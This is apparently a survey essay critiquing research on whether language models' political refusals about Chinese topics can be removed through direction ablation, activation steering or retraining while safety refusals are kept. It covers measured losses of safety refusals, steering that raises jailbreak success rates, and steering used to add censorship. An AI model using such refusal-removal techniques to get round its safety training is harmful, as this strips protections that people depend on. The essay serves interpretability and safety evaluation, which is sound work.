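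The distinction between harm and refusal suggests another test. If a model has learned to treat questions about Tiananmen as harmful requests, those questions should activate its harmfulness direction, and subtracting that direction should reduce the refusals. If it has instead memorized stock replies to particular subjects, it could refuse without activating that direction. DeepSeek-R1's empty reasoning on censored prompts hints at memorized replies.

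The October study suggests that erasing a safety direction would leave political limits mostly in place if a company imposes them through a system prompt. This matters little for a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can delete the system prompt.

The choice of prompts will affect any of these tests. A direction estimated by comparing questions about Tiananmen with questions about cooking would partly represent China, history or protest, and might have a low cosine similarity with a safety direction for that reason alone. Frank's pairs of similar events in different countries avoid much of this problem, especially if the model refuses questions about one event in each pair and answers questions about the other.

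## Where political and safety refusals sit inside the model

Frank's two 2026 studies come closest to testing these possibilities on political refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compares the political and safety directions in five open-weight models, erases them in some of the models, and examines what those models then write. *How Alignment Routes* looks for the components that make a model refuse after recognizing a sensitive subject. Both studies contain useful measurements, but some of Frank's conclusions go well beyond what the measurements support.

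### The angle between the two directions

Frank estimated both directions as differences in means. The political direction runs from 24 neutral prompts to 24 prompts on a narrow range of subjects sensitive in China. The safety direction comes from 120 pairs of prompts covering subjects such as hacking, fraud, violence and drugs. These are the cosines between the two at five depths in each model:

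| Depth | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest tested | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| Early | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Late | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

(The DeepSeek model here is a small one that the company trained on R1's answers.)

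The cosine c determines how much of one direction survives when someone erases the other. Call the political direction p and the safety direction s, both of length 1. Erasing s from p leaves p − cs, whose squared length is

1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

so the remaining length is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.06 that is 99.8%, which means that erasing the safety direction leaves the political one practically untouched. At c = 0.93 only 37% remains. GLM's cosine of 0.19 in the later layers leaves 98%, so the overlap has almost no effect by then.

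This arithmetic applies to plain erasure, which subtracts exactly the whole component along the erased direction. Frank's edits subtract more than that, which leaves each activation pointing the opposite way along that direction. An edit that subtracts exactly twice the component produces a mirror image, so the political direction keeps its full length and the part still pointing the original way is 1 − 2c². At c = 0.06 this is 99.3%, so the stronger edit makes little difference in four of the models. At c = 0.93 it is −73%, so the political signal in GLM's earliest layers would be reversed.

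For the four models with low cosines, Frank resampled the prompts to see how much the cosines could vary by chance. The 95% intervals all included zero, and the highest upper limit among the examples Frank gives was 0.11, so a moderate overlap in those models is unlikely.

GLM's result depends on the choice of political prompts. With a broader set of 24 covering eight topics, the cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Frank suggests that Zhipu may have reused the model's safety detection for narrow political subjects but not for political content generally. Wording is another possible explanation, because early layers carry a lot of information about it. The narrow political prompts and the harmful ones may have differed from their neutral counterparts in some similar way, such as length or phrasing. GLM's political direction is also estimated less reliably than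 Qwen3-8B's. Directions from resampled prompts had cosines of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, compared with over 0.95 in most layers of Qwen3-8B.

A bigger problem is that neither direction is strictly a refusal direction. Frank compared kinds of prompts, regardless of whether the model refused them, so both directions resemble Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction more than their refusal direction. A low cosine between the two shows that a model represents Chinese politics and harm differently, which few people would doubt, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model refuses.

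The models' behavior supports this reading. Yi refused none of Frank's political prompts in English, yet its cosines are similar to those of Qwen3-8B, which refused some. GLM-4-9B also refused none in English, though it has by far the largest overlap. Among these five models, the cosine doesn't predict whether a model refuses any political questions, so it is weak evidence of which mechanism produces the refusals.

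### Why eight pairs of prompts misled

Frank first estimated the safety direction from only eight pairs of prompts, which gave badly wrong cosines between the political and safety directions. Yi's cosine was 0.83, suggesting that the two directions nearly coincided, but it dropped to 0.06 with 120 pairs. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, the cosines were 0.14 to 0.45 with eight pairs and never exceeded 0.06 with 120. GLM's error went the other way, with a cosine of −0.11 from eight pairs and 0.93 from 120.

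Frank attributes the errors to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. The advice is sensible, but noise is probably not the whole explanation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors mostly point in directions unrelated to the political one. They should therefore pull a cosine toward zero, and Yi's went up to 0.83. Frank also drew many random sets of eight pairs from the full set, and the 95% interval for Yi's cosine was only 0.10 wide. (GLM's was 0.50 wide, so sample size clearly matters more in some models.)

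Joad and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the small number of prompts was the only problem. They estimated a refusal direction from almost 20,000 prompts, then from 100 small random subsets. The small-sample directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the full one, and none fell below 0.90. By contrast, Frank's directions from eight and 120 pairs had cosines of only 0.19 to 0.44 with each other. The original eight pairs probably differed systematically from the rest, perhaps because they shared some wording with the political prompts. If so, a large set of similar prompts could be just as misleading.

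Frank's political direction comes from only 24 pairs, fewer than the recommended minimum, but this matters little where the cosine is close to zero. Even if the estimate had a cosine of just 0.6 with the true political direction, a measured cosine of 0.04 would correspond to a true value of about 0.07.

Perfect probe accuracy can't settle the question either, since Frank's probes scored 100% even on shuffled labels. A probe could perfectly separate political prompts from harmful ones by vocabulary alone, which wouldn't be evidence about refusal. Frank's probes also scored 87.5 to 100% on political subjects left out of training, but that doesn't show what the models do after detecting a sensitive subject.

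### Erasing each direction in Qwen3-8B

Erasing a direction and reading the model's answers gives more direct evidence. Frank did this in Qwen3-8B at a range of strengths and sorted the responses to political prompts by content.

| Response | Political direction erased (96 responses) | Safety direction erased (48 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
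| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Erasing the political direction ended the refusals but produced almost no accurate answers. The model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticize the Communist Party. Frank reports that 72% of the responses contained wrong events or dates. Those two categories add up to 59%, so the 72% seems to include the generic responses too.

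Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's political direction is entangled with its factual knowledge, so that erasing the signal that a question is about Tiananmen also erases what the model knows about Tiananmen. The loss may come partly from how Frank estimated the direction. The difference between questions about Tiananmen and questions about other things includes the subject itself, and a model that can no longer tell which famous act of violence a question concerns might well answer about a different one. A direction estimated from refused and answered questions about the same subjects would contain less information about the subject, and erasing it might do less damage. The strength of the edits could also matter, since the responses come from edits of many strengths and nearly a fifth were garbled.

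The effect of the safety edit is harder to judge. In one passage, Frank writes that erasing the safety direction "removes political censorship" in Qwen3-8B, although that direction is almost perpendicular to the political one. But 58% of the responses were still refusals or evasions, and none was fully accurate. The figures combine edits of all strengths, so the weaker edits may account for some of the remaining refusals.

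The size of the safety edit's effect is also unclear, because there is no count of how many of these exact prompts the unedited model refused. A fall to 35% would be strong evidence that the safety direction helps cause political refusals if the unedited model had refused nearly all of them, as it did with Frank's original Tiananmen prompts. But it refused only about 24% of a broader set, and a similar rate on these prompts would mean there was no evidence of a reduction.

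Even the evidence that the political edit removes refusals is weaker than it first seems. Frank had used four of the eight Tiananmen prompts in the original test to choose the strength of the edit. Frank ran a new test with separate prompts and considers the problem resolved. But the unedited model already answered both new Tiananmen prompts and all eight broader political prompts, so the edit had no refusals to remove. At two of the six depths tested, the edited model refused one of the eight broader prompts.

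The political direction also seems quite specific to Tiananmen. When Frank erased a direction estimated from a broader set of political prompts, refusals fell only from 23.6% to about 18%. In Frank's second study, an automated count found that Qwen3-8B refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of 112 about 14 other sensitive subjects. This is consistent with the model having learned stock replies to particular questions. But the automated count was conservative. In another run on 120 political prompts, an automated check found nine refusals, while two human readers counted 22 and 44.

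### A small gain in the other models

Frank writes in the abstract that removing the political direction "eliminates censorship and restores accurate factual output in most models tested". The models tested were GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. People classified 96 of these models' responses to political prompts, 32 from the unedited models and 32 after each of two edits.

| Response | No edit | Political direction erased | Safety direction erased |
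|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Fabricated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 of 32, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Evasive answers fell from six to four, so the edit didn't eliminate them. The abstract's wording is far too strong for these numbers. We also can't tell from the pooled counts whether accuracy improved in each of the three models, since each contributed only about a third of the responses.

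This test also could not have shown much about refusals, because the four categories account for 31 of the 32 responses without an edit, leaving at most one outright refusal. Frank reports elsewhere that erasing the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models given a different test, while erasing sentiment, formality or random directions had little effect. Before that edit, GLM had refused five of 48 prompts, Phi three and DeepSeek two. Eliminating a handful of refusals is some evidence that the political direction matters, but weak support for a general claim.

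Erasing the safety direction did about as well as erasing the political one. If partly factual answers count as improvements, the totals are 20 without an edit, 24 with the political edit and 25 with the safety edit. The samples may be too small to reveal a real difference between the edits, but these results don't show that removing political censorship from the three models requires a political direction.

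People coded the responses, which matters because automated coding can overcount evasion. Google's Gemini labeled 45% of the same 96 responses as evasive, compared with 16% for the human coder. Most of the responses it wrongly flagged were partly factual or generic.

Frank writes that the ablation results show that the political edit "does not disrupt safety behavior", but those results don't include a count of harmful requests refused after the edit. To show that the edit can remove political refusals and leave safety refusals in place, Frank would also need to test harmful requests on the edited model. Low cosines make it plausible that safety refusals would survive, but that is an indirect argument about later layers that Frank didn't test.

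If safety refusals did survive, Frank's method might be part of the reason. Before erasing the political direction, Frank removed any part that it shared with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing or safety, so that the edit would leave those alone. This step may have been unnecessary, because in DeepSeek the direction had the same effect on political refusals with or without it. Frank didn't make the same full comparison in the other models.

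### A direction that doesn't transfer

Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B. The model refused four of 48 prompts instead of five, and the transferred direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM's own political direction. Frank couldn't do the same with DeepSeek or Phi because their activations have 3,584 and 3,072 entries, while Qwen's have 4,096.

Frank interprets the failure as evidence that each laboratory's training produces its own routing. But the transfer would probably fail even if Qwen and GLM censored in the same way. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the 1,000th entry of an activation to represent the same thing in both models. A fairer test would first match the two spaces, using both models' activations on the same ordinary text, and then transfer the political direction. Frank's result still means that anyone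 who wants to edit a model this way must estimate the direction in that model.

### An early trigger and later amplifiers

Frank's second study looks at attention heads instead of directions. It examines Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B in detail, using 120 pairs of prompts. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

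Looking for the heads that push most strongly toward refusal words misses an important one, so Frank swapped the activations of selected heads between the prompts in each pair. If a head helps to trigger the special treatment of Tiananmen, giving it the Berlin activation should make the model's ordinary answer more likely, and giving it the Tiananmen activation during the Berlin prompt should make that answer less likely. In Qwen3-8B, one head in the middle of the model, which Frank calls a gate, passed both tests, although its direct contribution to the output was under 1% of the total.

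Frank then silenced the gate and measured how strongly later heads pushed toward refusal. Five of the six later heads tested in Qwen pushed less, as did three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. Frank calls such heads amplifiers because they strengthen a signal that depends partly on the gate. In each model, one head pushed more strongly, so the gate doesn't simply switch on every later head.

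The effects are statistically reliable but small. Swapping the gate's activation closed 1.1% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 3.4% in Phi and 8.4% in Gemma. In a check on 20 of the Qwen pairs, silencing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths, one of which reached 7.7%.

Frank also limited the swap tests to ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so a stronger trigger might exist among the others. The MLPs may matter more than any head. Swapping the activations of the most influential MLP layers changed an internal measure of the political signal two to five times as much as swapping the gate's.

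In Phi, a group of heads strongly affects refusals, but the gate has little effect by itself. In the October 2026 version of the study, people judged 198 of Phi's responses to harmful requests, 33 for each of six conditions. Phi refused all 33 requests normally and 32 after an intervention on the gate alone. It refused 30 after an intervention on five heads around the gate, and also 30 after one on seven heads in a later layer. Intervening on ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to eight. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected groups of heads only reduced refusals from 30 to 29, even though silencing its gate had weakened later heads.

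Frank has become more cautious about how widely the pattern holds. In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Frank reported the "same motif in twelve models" and called the gate causally necessary. In the October version, Frank makes the full claim for three models and treats the heads found in the other nine as candidates. In a Llama model, the leading candidate moved to a different layer when Frank used 120 prompt pairs instead of 16.

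Frank's experiments don't establish that one circuit handles both political and harmful prompts, because no reported experiment tests the same heads in one model on both kinds. Frank found Qwen's gate with 24 pairs of political prompts and confirmed it with two larger political sets. Phi's human-scored refusals were all responses to harmful requests. When Frank disguised the wording of prompts, the gates lost much of their influence in all three models, but the prompts were political in Qwen and harmful in Phi and Gemma.

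Finding a gate and amplifiers in each case suggests that models may organize political and safety refusals in a similar way, but the two kinds could still use entirely separate parts. Frank already has the Qwen heads and the 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests needed to test this directly. If silencing Qwen's political gate also weakened its refusals of harmful requests, the two kinds would share at least part of their routing.

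### Three senses of "separable"

Calling political and safety refusals separable can mean that the model represents them differently, that different mechanisms cause them, or that someone can remove one kind and leave the other. None of these claims implies the others, and Frank's evidence is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

Whether political and safety refusals have distinct representations depends on what one can read from the activations. The low cosines in four of Frank's models support distinct representations, though they compare political and harmful subjects more than the refusals themselves. The result for GLM is unclear because its cosine changes so much with the prompts.

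Political and safety refusals have distinct causes if disabling whatever produces one has no effect on the other. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee this, because erasing one can still weaken the other in later layers, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* showed. Frank didn't check whether erasing the political direction weakens the safety direction in this way, or the reverse.

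Two kinds of refusal can also have separate causes in the middle of a model and a shared one near the end. Khindkar and Povarova found signs of this with harmful requests and questions about the system prompt. They scored Gemma-2-9B's compliance from 0 to 5. Switching off features associated with harm in a middle layer raised compliance by 0.85 points for harmful requests but only 0.05 for system prompt questions. The same kind of edit in a late layer raised it by 0.75 and 0.65 points. Khindkar and Povarova favor two distinct mechanisms, but the late-layer result would also fit a model in which different reasons for refusing lead to a common stage that produces the refusal. They tested at most 20 prompts of each kind, so neither explanation is secure, and political refusals might behave differently.

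Someone who wants a model to discuss 1989 but not help with fraud needs an edit that removes political refusals and leaves safety refusals in place. This could work even if both kinds of refusal depend on a shared decision, because an edit could remove the political reason for refusing before it reaches that decision. Even if the causes are distinct, the available edits may be too coarse to separate them. The edit also has to preserve the model's political knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, the political direction is almost perpendicular to the safety direction, but erasing it also destroyed the facts needed for a useful answer.

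Testing whether political and safety refusals can be edited independently requires counting refusals of political prompts and harmful requests before and after the same edit, and checking whether the new political answers are true. Frank checked the political answers but didn't test harmful requests. Researchers working on selective steering have included harmful requests in their tests.

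## Experiments that remove political refusals and keep safety refusals

García-Ferrero and colleagues ran the most direct test of selective steering, using it to weaken a political refusal direction in Qwen3-Next-80B. The model's refusal rate on their 340 prompts about Chinese politics fell from 92% to 24%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 99 both before and after steering.

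Ablation can remove most political refusals in at least one model with no visible loss of safety refusals. But ablating seven other estimates of the direction in the same model also removed some safety refusals, and two smaller models lost many more.

### Eight estimates of one direction

García-Ferrero and colleagues estimated the direction by having Qwen answer each prompt and using the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models to judge how clearly each answer was a refusal. Unlike Frank's political direction, the resulting direction separates refused prompts from answered ones. This makes it closer to a true refusal direction, though the two groups of prompts still differ in subject.

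The researchers tried two sets of prompts. The narrow set has 579 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 562 general questions about China. The varied set has 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 ordinary ones, including programming, mathematics and casual conversation. For each set, they calculated the plain difference in means between the two groups and three refinements of it. One gives more weight to prompts with clear-cut scores, another corrects for variation among ordinary prompts, and the last does both.

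| Comparison prompts | Estimate | Political refusals | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No steering) | | 92% | 99% |
| Narrow | Difference in means | 33% | 81% |
| Narrow | Corrected for variation | 27% | 82% |
| Narrow | Weighted | 55% | 91% |
| Narrow | Weighted and corrected | 47% | 90% |
| Varied | Difference in means | 59% | 92% |
| Varied | Corrected for variation | 67% | 87% |
| Varied | Weighted | 34% | 84% |
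| Varied | Weighted and corrected | 24% | 99% |

With each of the first seven estimates, the model lost about one point of safety refusal for every two to five points of political refusal removed, as one would expect if the two kinds overlap. The eighth removed the most political refusals and did not reduce safety refusals.

The earlier map can illustrate the correction for variation. Suppose ordinary prompts are spread widely from east to west, depending on whether they ask for code or conversation, but hardly at all from north to south. If the refused prompts are on average three steps east and four steps north of the ordinary ones, the steps north set them apart, because many ordinary prompts lie just as far east. The corrected direction therefore points almost due north, and subtracting it disturbs the model's other work less. A varied comparison set helps because it contains more of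 the ordinary variation that the correction should discount.

This explains why the edit might be cleaner, but not why it should spare safety refusals in particular. One possible reason is that ordinary prompts differ in how close they come to being refused, with a question about medication presumably closer than an arithmetic problem. The correction would then discount general caution, which safety refusals also depend on, and keep what is specific to politics. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't compare their direction with one for safety refusals to check this.

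Their results only partly fit the explanation. On the varied set, the correction without the weighting did worse than the plain difference in means on both measures. The researchers credit a neutral reference point that the weighted methods use, but those methods subtract it from both averages, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The varied set also contains more than twice as many political prompts as the narrow one, which alone could have helped.

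It is also unclear what the varied set contains. García-Ferrero and colleagues say they merged in Cyberey and Evans's data, which includes several collections of harmful prompts. Yet their total of 5,209 is exactly the sum of the 1,497 political and 3,712 ordinary prompts. If harmful prompts were among the refused ones, it is surprising that safety refusals survived. If they were in the comparison group, the direction would separate political prompts from both harmful and ordinary ones, and that alone might explain the 99%.

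The researchers also suggest that their results complicate the single-direction account, because the ten largest entries of the steering vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. But the number of entries that contribute to a vector has no bearing on how many directions control refusal. The direction (0.6, 0.8) on the map, for example, is a single direction even though both its coordinates are nonzero.

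### How much safety the 99% covers

A hundred requests is a small sample. A model that refuses 95% of such requests overall would still refuse at least 99 out of a hundred about 4% of the time. García-Ferrero and colleagues also picked the best of eight estimates by their results on the same two tests, which makes a lucky result more likely. Repeating the test on new harmful requests would address both problems.

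The judge counts both garbled text and state-aligned answers as refusals. This makes the result on political prompts more convincing, since the model couldn't lower its refusal rate by producing garbled text or repeating the official account. But it makes the result on harmful requests less convincing, because a garbled answer would count as a safety refusal. There were probably few garbled answers, since the steered model did well on most general benchmarks.

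JailbreakBench can also miss some of the most likely losses, because it tests fraud, disinformation and other ordinary crimes and so gives little information about requests that are both political and harmful. Some of the political prompts used by García-Ferrero and colleagues are harmful, so they aimed for a refusal rate of 30 to 40%, or 102 to 136 prompts. The steered model refused 81. If their estimate is right, it answered at least 21 to 55 prompts that it should have refused, even if every remaining refusal was justified. They describe the political refusals as fully removed, but by their own standard the edit may have gone too far.

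The political test prompts come from the same public collection as many of those used to estimate the direction. No prompt appears in both groups, but the experiment tests whether steering works on new questions of a familiar kind, not on new subjects.

Steering also made Qwen worse at some tasks. Its score on the engineering questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, fell from 77% to 68%. Its philosophy score fell from 73% to 70%, while its scores for health, arithmetic and following instructions barely changed. Steering with any of the eight estimates lowered the engineering score, and the estimate that preserved safety best lowered it most. The researchers tested only three of the exam's subjects, so it is unclear whether engineering is unusual.

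### Is it a matter of size?

García-Ferrero and colleagues applied their best method to two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. In the model that reasons before answering, political refusals fell from 81% to 35% and safety refusals from 98% to 78%. In the model that answers directly, political refusals fell from 89% to 33% and safety refusals from 99% to 55%, so it would answer nearly half of the harmful requests.

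The researchers believe that the 80-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to represent different kinds of refusal separately, and that the small models compress them into similar representations. Wollschläger and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that the directions that control refusal span more dimensions in larger Qwen models.

Three models are too few to establish that size explains the difference. The large model also has a different design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The two small models are the same size, yet one lost 20 points of safety refusal and the other 44, so something besides size matters. The method also matters, since the large model lost 18 points with the plain difference in means and the narrow set, almost as many as the small reasoning model lost with the best method. Frank's low cosines in four models with at most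 9 billion parameters don't support the size explanation, though they mostly compare subjects and not refusals.

A proper test would apply all eight estimates to models of several sizes with the same design. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that how much safety a model loses varies a great deal from model to model, and that anyone who edits a new model has to measure that loss again.

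### Retraining on political subjects

Companies had already tried to remove only political refusals, by training models on examples instead of steering them. The best-known case is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

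Training on new examples about politics should, in principle, spare safety refusals, because the examples don't teach the model to help with fraud. But training can also change behavior that its examples don't cover, and Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, doesn't show whether the safety refusals remained. It reports tests on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts and on mathematics and reasoning, but none on harmful requests.

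Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found none of R1's patterns of censorship in the answers. The new answers may be less accurate than R1's, though. On a sample of 600 prompts, the researchers compared them with answers they got from R1 by prompting it in a way that avoids its censorship. One AI judge rated R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989, which the first judge marked as false. No one checked the judges' choices by hand, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

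Most of the outside evidence on safety comes from a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched several models, including this one, for subjects they refuse. The R1 1776 model still refused requests about hacking, human trafficking, harassment, fraud and violations of privacy. It answered requests about drugs, academic dishonesty and workplace issues, all of which the DeepSeek model of the same size had refused.

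This apparent partial loss of safety may only be Perplexity's version returning to Meta's standards, since Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model from which both descend, answers requests in the same three categories. The search also marks whole categories as refused or answered, so it could easily miss a moderate weakening within one of them.

Rager and colleagues compressed Perplexity's retrained model by storing its weights less precisely, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. The compressed version again refused political subjects in line with the Chinese government's positions, although the full version didn't. Perplexity's retraining had apparently suppressed the political refusals without removing what produces them. Tests of the full model may therefore fail to predict how the copies people use will behave, and this could also be true of safety refusals.

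The original R1 was also less safe than most models, so R1 1776 could be as safe as R1 and still answer many harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful responses to 58.8% of requests for misinformation and to a substantial number about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered only 3.6% of the requests about weapons and refused everything else.

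Microsoft retrained R1 to remove its political refusals and keep its safety refusals at the same time. The model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, describes about 350,000 multilingual training examples on subjects where R1 was biased, plus 110,000 safety and refusal examples from a public dataset. On 3,300 prompts that R1 had blocked, in 11 languages, the new model answered 99.3%, the same as R1 1776. (The card says "blocked 99.3%", which must be a slip for "unblocked".) On 320 queries about harmful content, it did better than both R1 and R1 1776.

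A company ran this test to compare its own model with a competitor's, and the queries include copyright violations as well as serious dangers. Even so, political refusals nearly disappeared while safety improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two must rise and fall together. The test doesn't show whether the political examples weakened safety by themselves, because the safety examples could have made up for the loss. That may not matter much to a developer, who can train safety refusals back in if a political edit damages them.

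Microsoft also reports that R1 1776 became significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese. According to Perplexity's model card, R1 1776 performed on par with R1 on several benchmarks. Both reports can be right, since removing political censorship can evidently damage abilities that the developer's benchmarks don't test.

### Multiverse's edited models

García-Ferrero and the other two researchers work for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells modified models. In November 2025, about a month before their paper appeared, the company announced DeepSeek R1 Slim, a version of R1 with more than 300 billion of its 671 billion parameters removed. According to Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), the company located the weights responsible for political restrictions, deleted them, then trained the model further to restore its accuracy.

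According to the announcement, the model's safety protections "remain intact". But the tests it lists are six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, plus unspecified tests of political censorship, and none of them measures safety refusals. The company also set up an ethics committee with external advisers, which is sensible but doesn't replace measuring those refusals.

The paper's 99% figure is for a Qwen model steered as it runs. It doesn't indicate how R1 Slim performs, because R1 Slim is a DeepSeek model that had almost half its weights deleted and was then retrained. Even among Qwen models, the same steering method lowered the scores of two others by 20 and 44 points.

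The company's later claims are even harder to assess. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) introduces two more models that "answer fully, on any topic", but says in the same paragraph that they keep the restrictions on harmful subjects. Its evidence is an internal benchmark that mixes Chinese political prompts with other sensitive prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). On this benchmark, the edited models respond about as often as Llama 3.3-70B and a model from the French company Mistral.

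A higher response rate on such a mixture is an improvement if it comes from the political prompts but a worse result if it comes from the jailbreaks, so interpreting it requires separate figures for each. The company can clearly produce these, since its researchers reported political and safety refusals separately for every model in their paper.

Multiverse has a commercial interest in this work, so the 80-billion-parameter result would be more convincing if another group repeated it. The paper is still worth taking seriously because it includes unfavorable results, such as the small model that answered 45 of 100 harmful requests.

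### What steering for other purposes does to safety

An edit can weaken safety refusals even when it targets something other than refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families toward traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness. They gave the models the JailbreakBench requests, both in plain wording and with simple, well-known attacks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of these attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

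A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect on safety. Steering toward flattery generally made models easier to attack, but steering toward hostility to LGBTQ people made them harder to attack. The effect depended on the angle between the trait's direction and the refusal direction, with safety weakening when the trait pointed away from refusal and strengthening when it pointed toward it. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect under one type of attack. In the smallest, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it explained almost nothing.

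With plain requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points, and the large changes appeared mostly under attack. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested their steered Qwen model only with plain requests. It might refuse 99 of them and still have become much more vulnerable to attack, but nobody has checked.

Among the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more sensitive to how far a steering vector pointed toward or away from refusal. Size may help a model keep political and safety refusals separate, as García-Ferrero and colleagues suppose, but it doesn't make safety refusals more robust in general and, if anything, a badly aimed vector does more damage in a larger model.

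*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) describes a way to repair an existing steering vector that weakens safety. The method searches for the part of the vector that causes the weakening and removes it, while requiring that the vector still have its intended effect and that the model not start refusing harmless requests.

They tested the method on vectors for three traits, with harmful requests presented plainly and under six kinds of attack. These are the average shares of requests that drew an unsafe response:

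| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering without the standard refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering with the repaired vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88 to 113% of their intended effect on average and also resisted three kinds of attack not used in the search. The obvious remedy, removing the standard refusal direction from the vector, achieved much less. That fits the evidence that a model has several refusal directions, and it suggests that removing a political direction could weaken safety refusals even if that direction is perpendicular to the standard safety direction.

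The two conditions were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one vector in Llama, attacks almost never worked, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. Testing an edit only on harmful requests could therefore make a model that refuses nearly everything look safe.

No one has yet applied this repair to a political direction, and it might work less well there. Self-awareness and refusal differ, so a vector can lose its effect on one and keep its effect on the other. A political direction is itself meant to remove refusals, so its effect on political refusals may be harder to separate from its effect on safety refusals. The eighth estimate in Qwen is a reason for optimism, because it seems to have separated them without any explicit instruction to protect safety. An obvious next experiment would be to add that instruction to the search for a political direction.

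### Control works in both directions

Selective editing can add political refusals as easily as it can remove them. García-Ferrero and colleagues reversed the sign of their steering and asked Qwen about politics around the world, including whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. When the researchers pushed for 100%, the model also refused most ordinary prompts.

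Retraining can also add censorship with very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects absent from the training examples. A method that treats political refusals as a separate part of a model is therefore as useful for adding censorship as for removing it.

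Being able to keep safety refusals while removing political ones doesn't mean people will choose to keep them. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt their technique to disable safety training, but reply that methods and models for that purpose are already public. They are right that their paper therefore adds little to the danger, but with those alternatives available, it also does little to reduce it. The makers of community tools want to remove every refusal they can, and a more precise method won't change that.

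Removing only political refusals also takes work. It requires finding prompts that the model refuses for political reasons, choosing suitable comparisons, and testing the edited model on harmful requests, preferably under adversarial attack. Most of these steps are unnecessary when the goal is to remove all refusals. A company with customers and a reputation has reasons to take them, but Perplexity and Multiverse both released edited models without publishing measurements of the safety refusals that remained.

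## Censorship that remains after refusals are removed

A model can still be censored after its refusals are removed. The edited Qwen model that Ko tested no longer refused questions about 1989, but it still agreed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. It also used the Chinese government's names for the events of 1989 without attribution. If most of a model's censorship consists of state-aligned answers like these, removing its refusals will achieve little.

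### Official answers in Chinese

Frank had people review 128 responses to sensitive prompts in Chinese. A response could get more than one label, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
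| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

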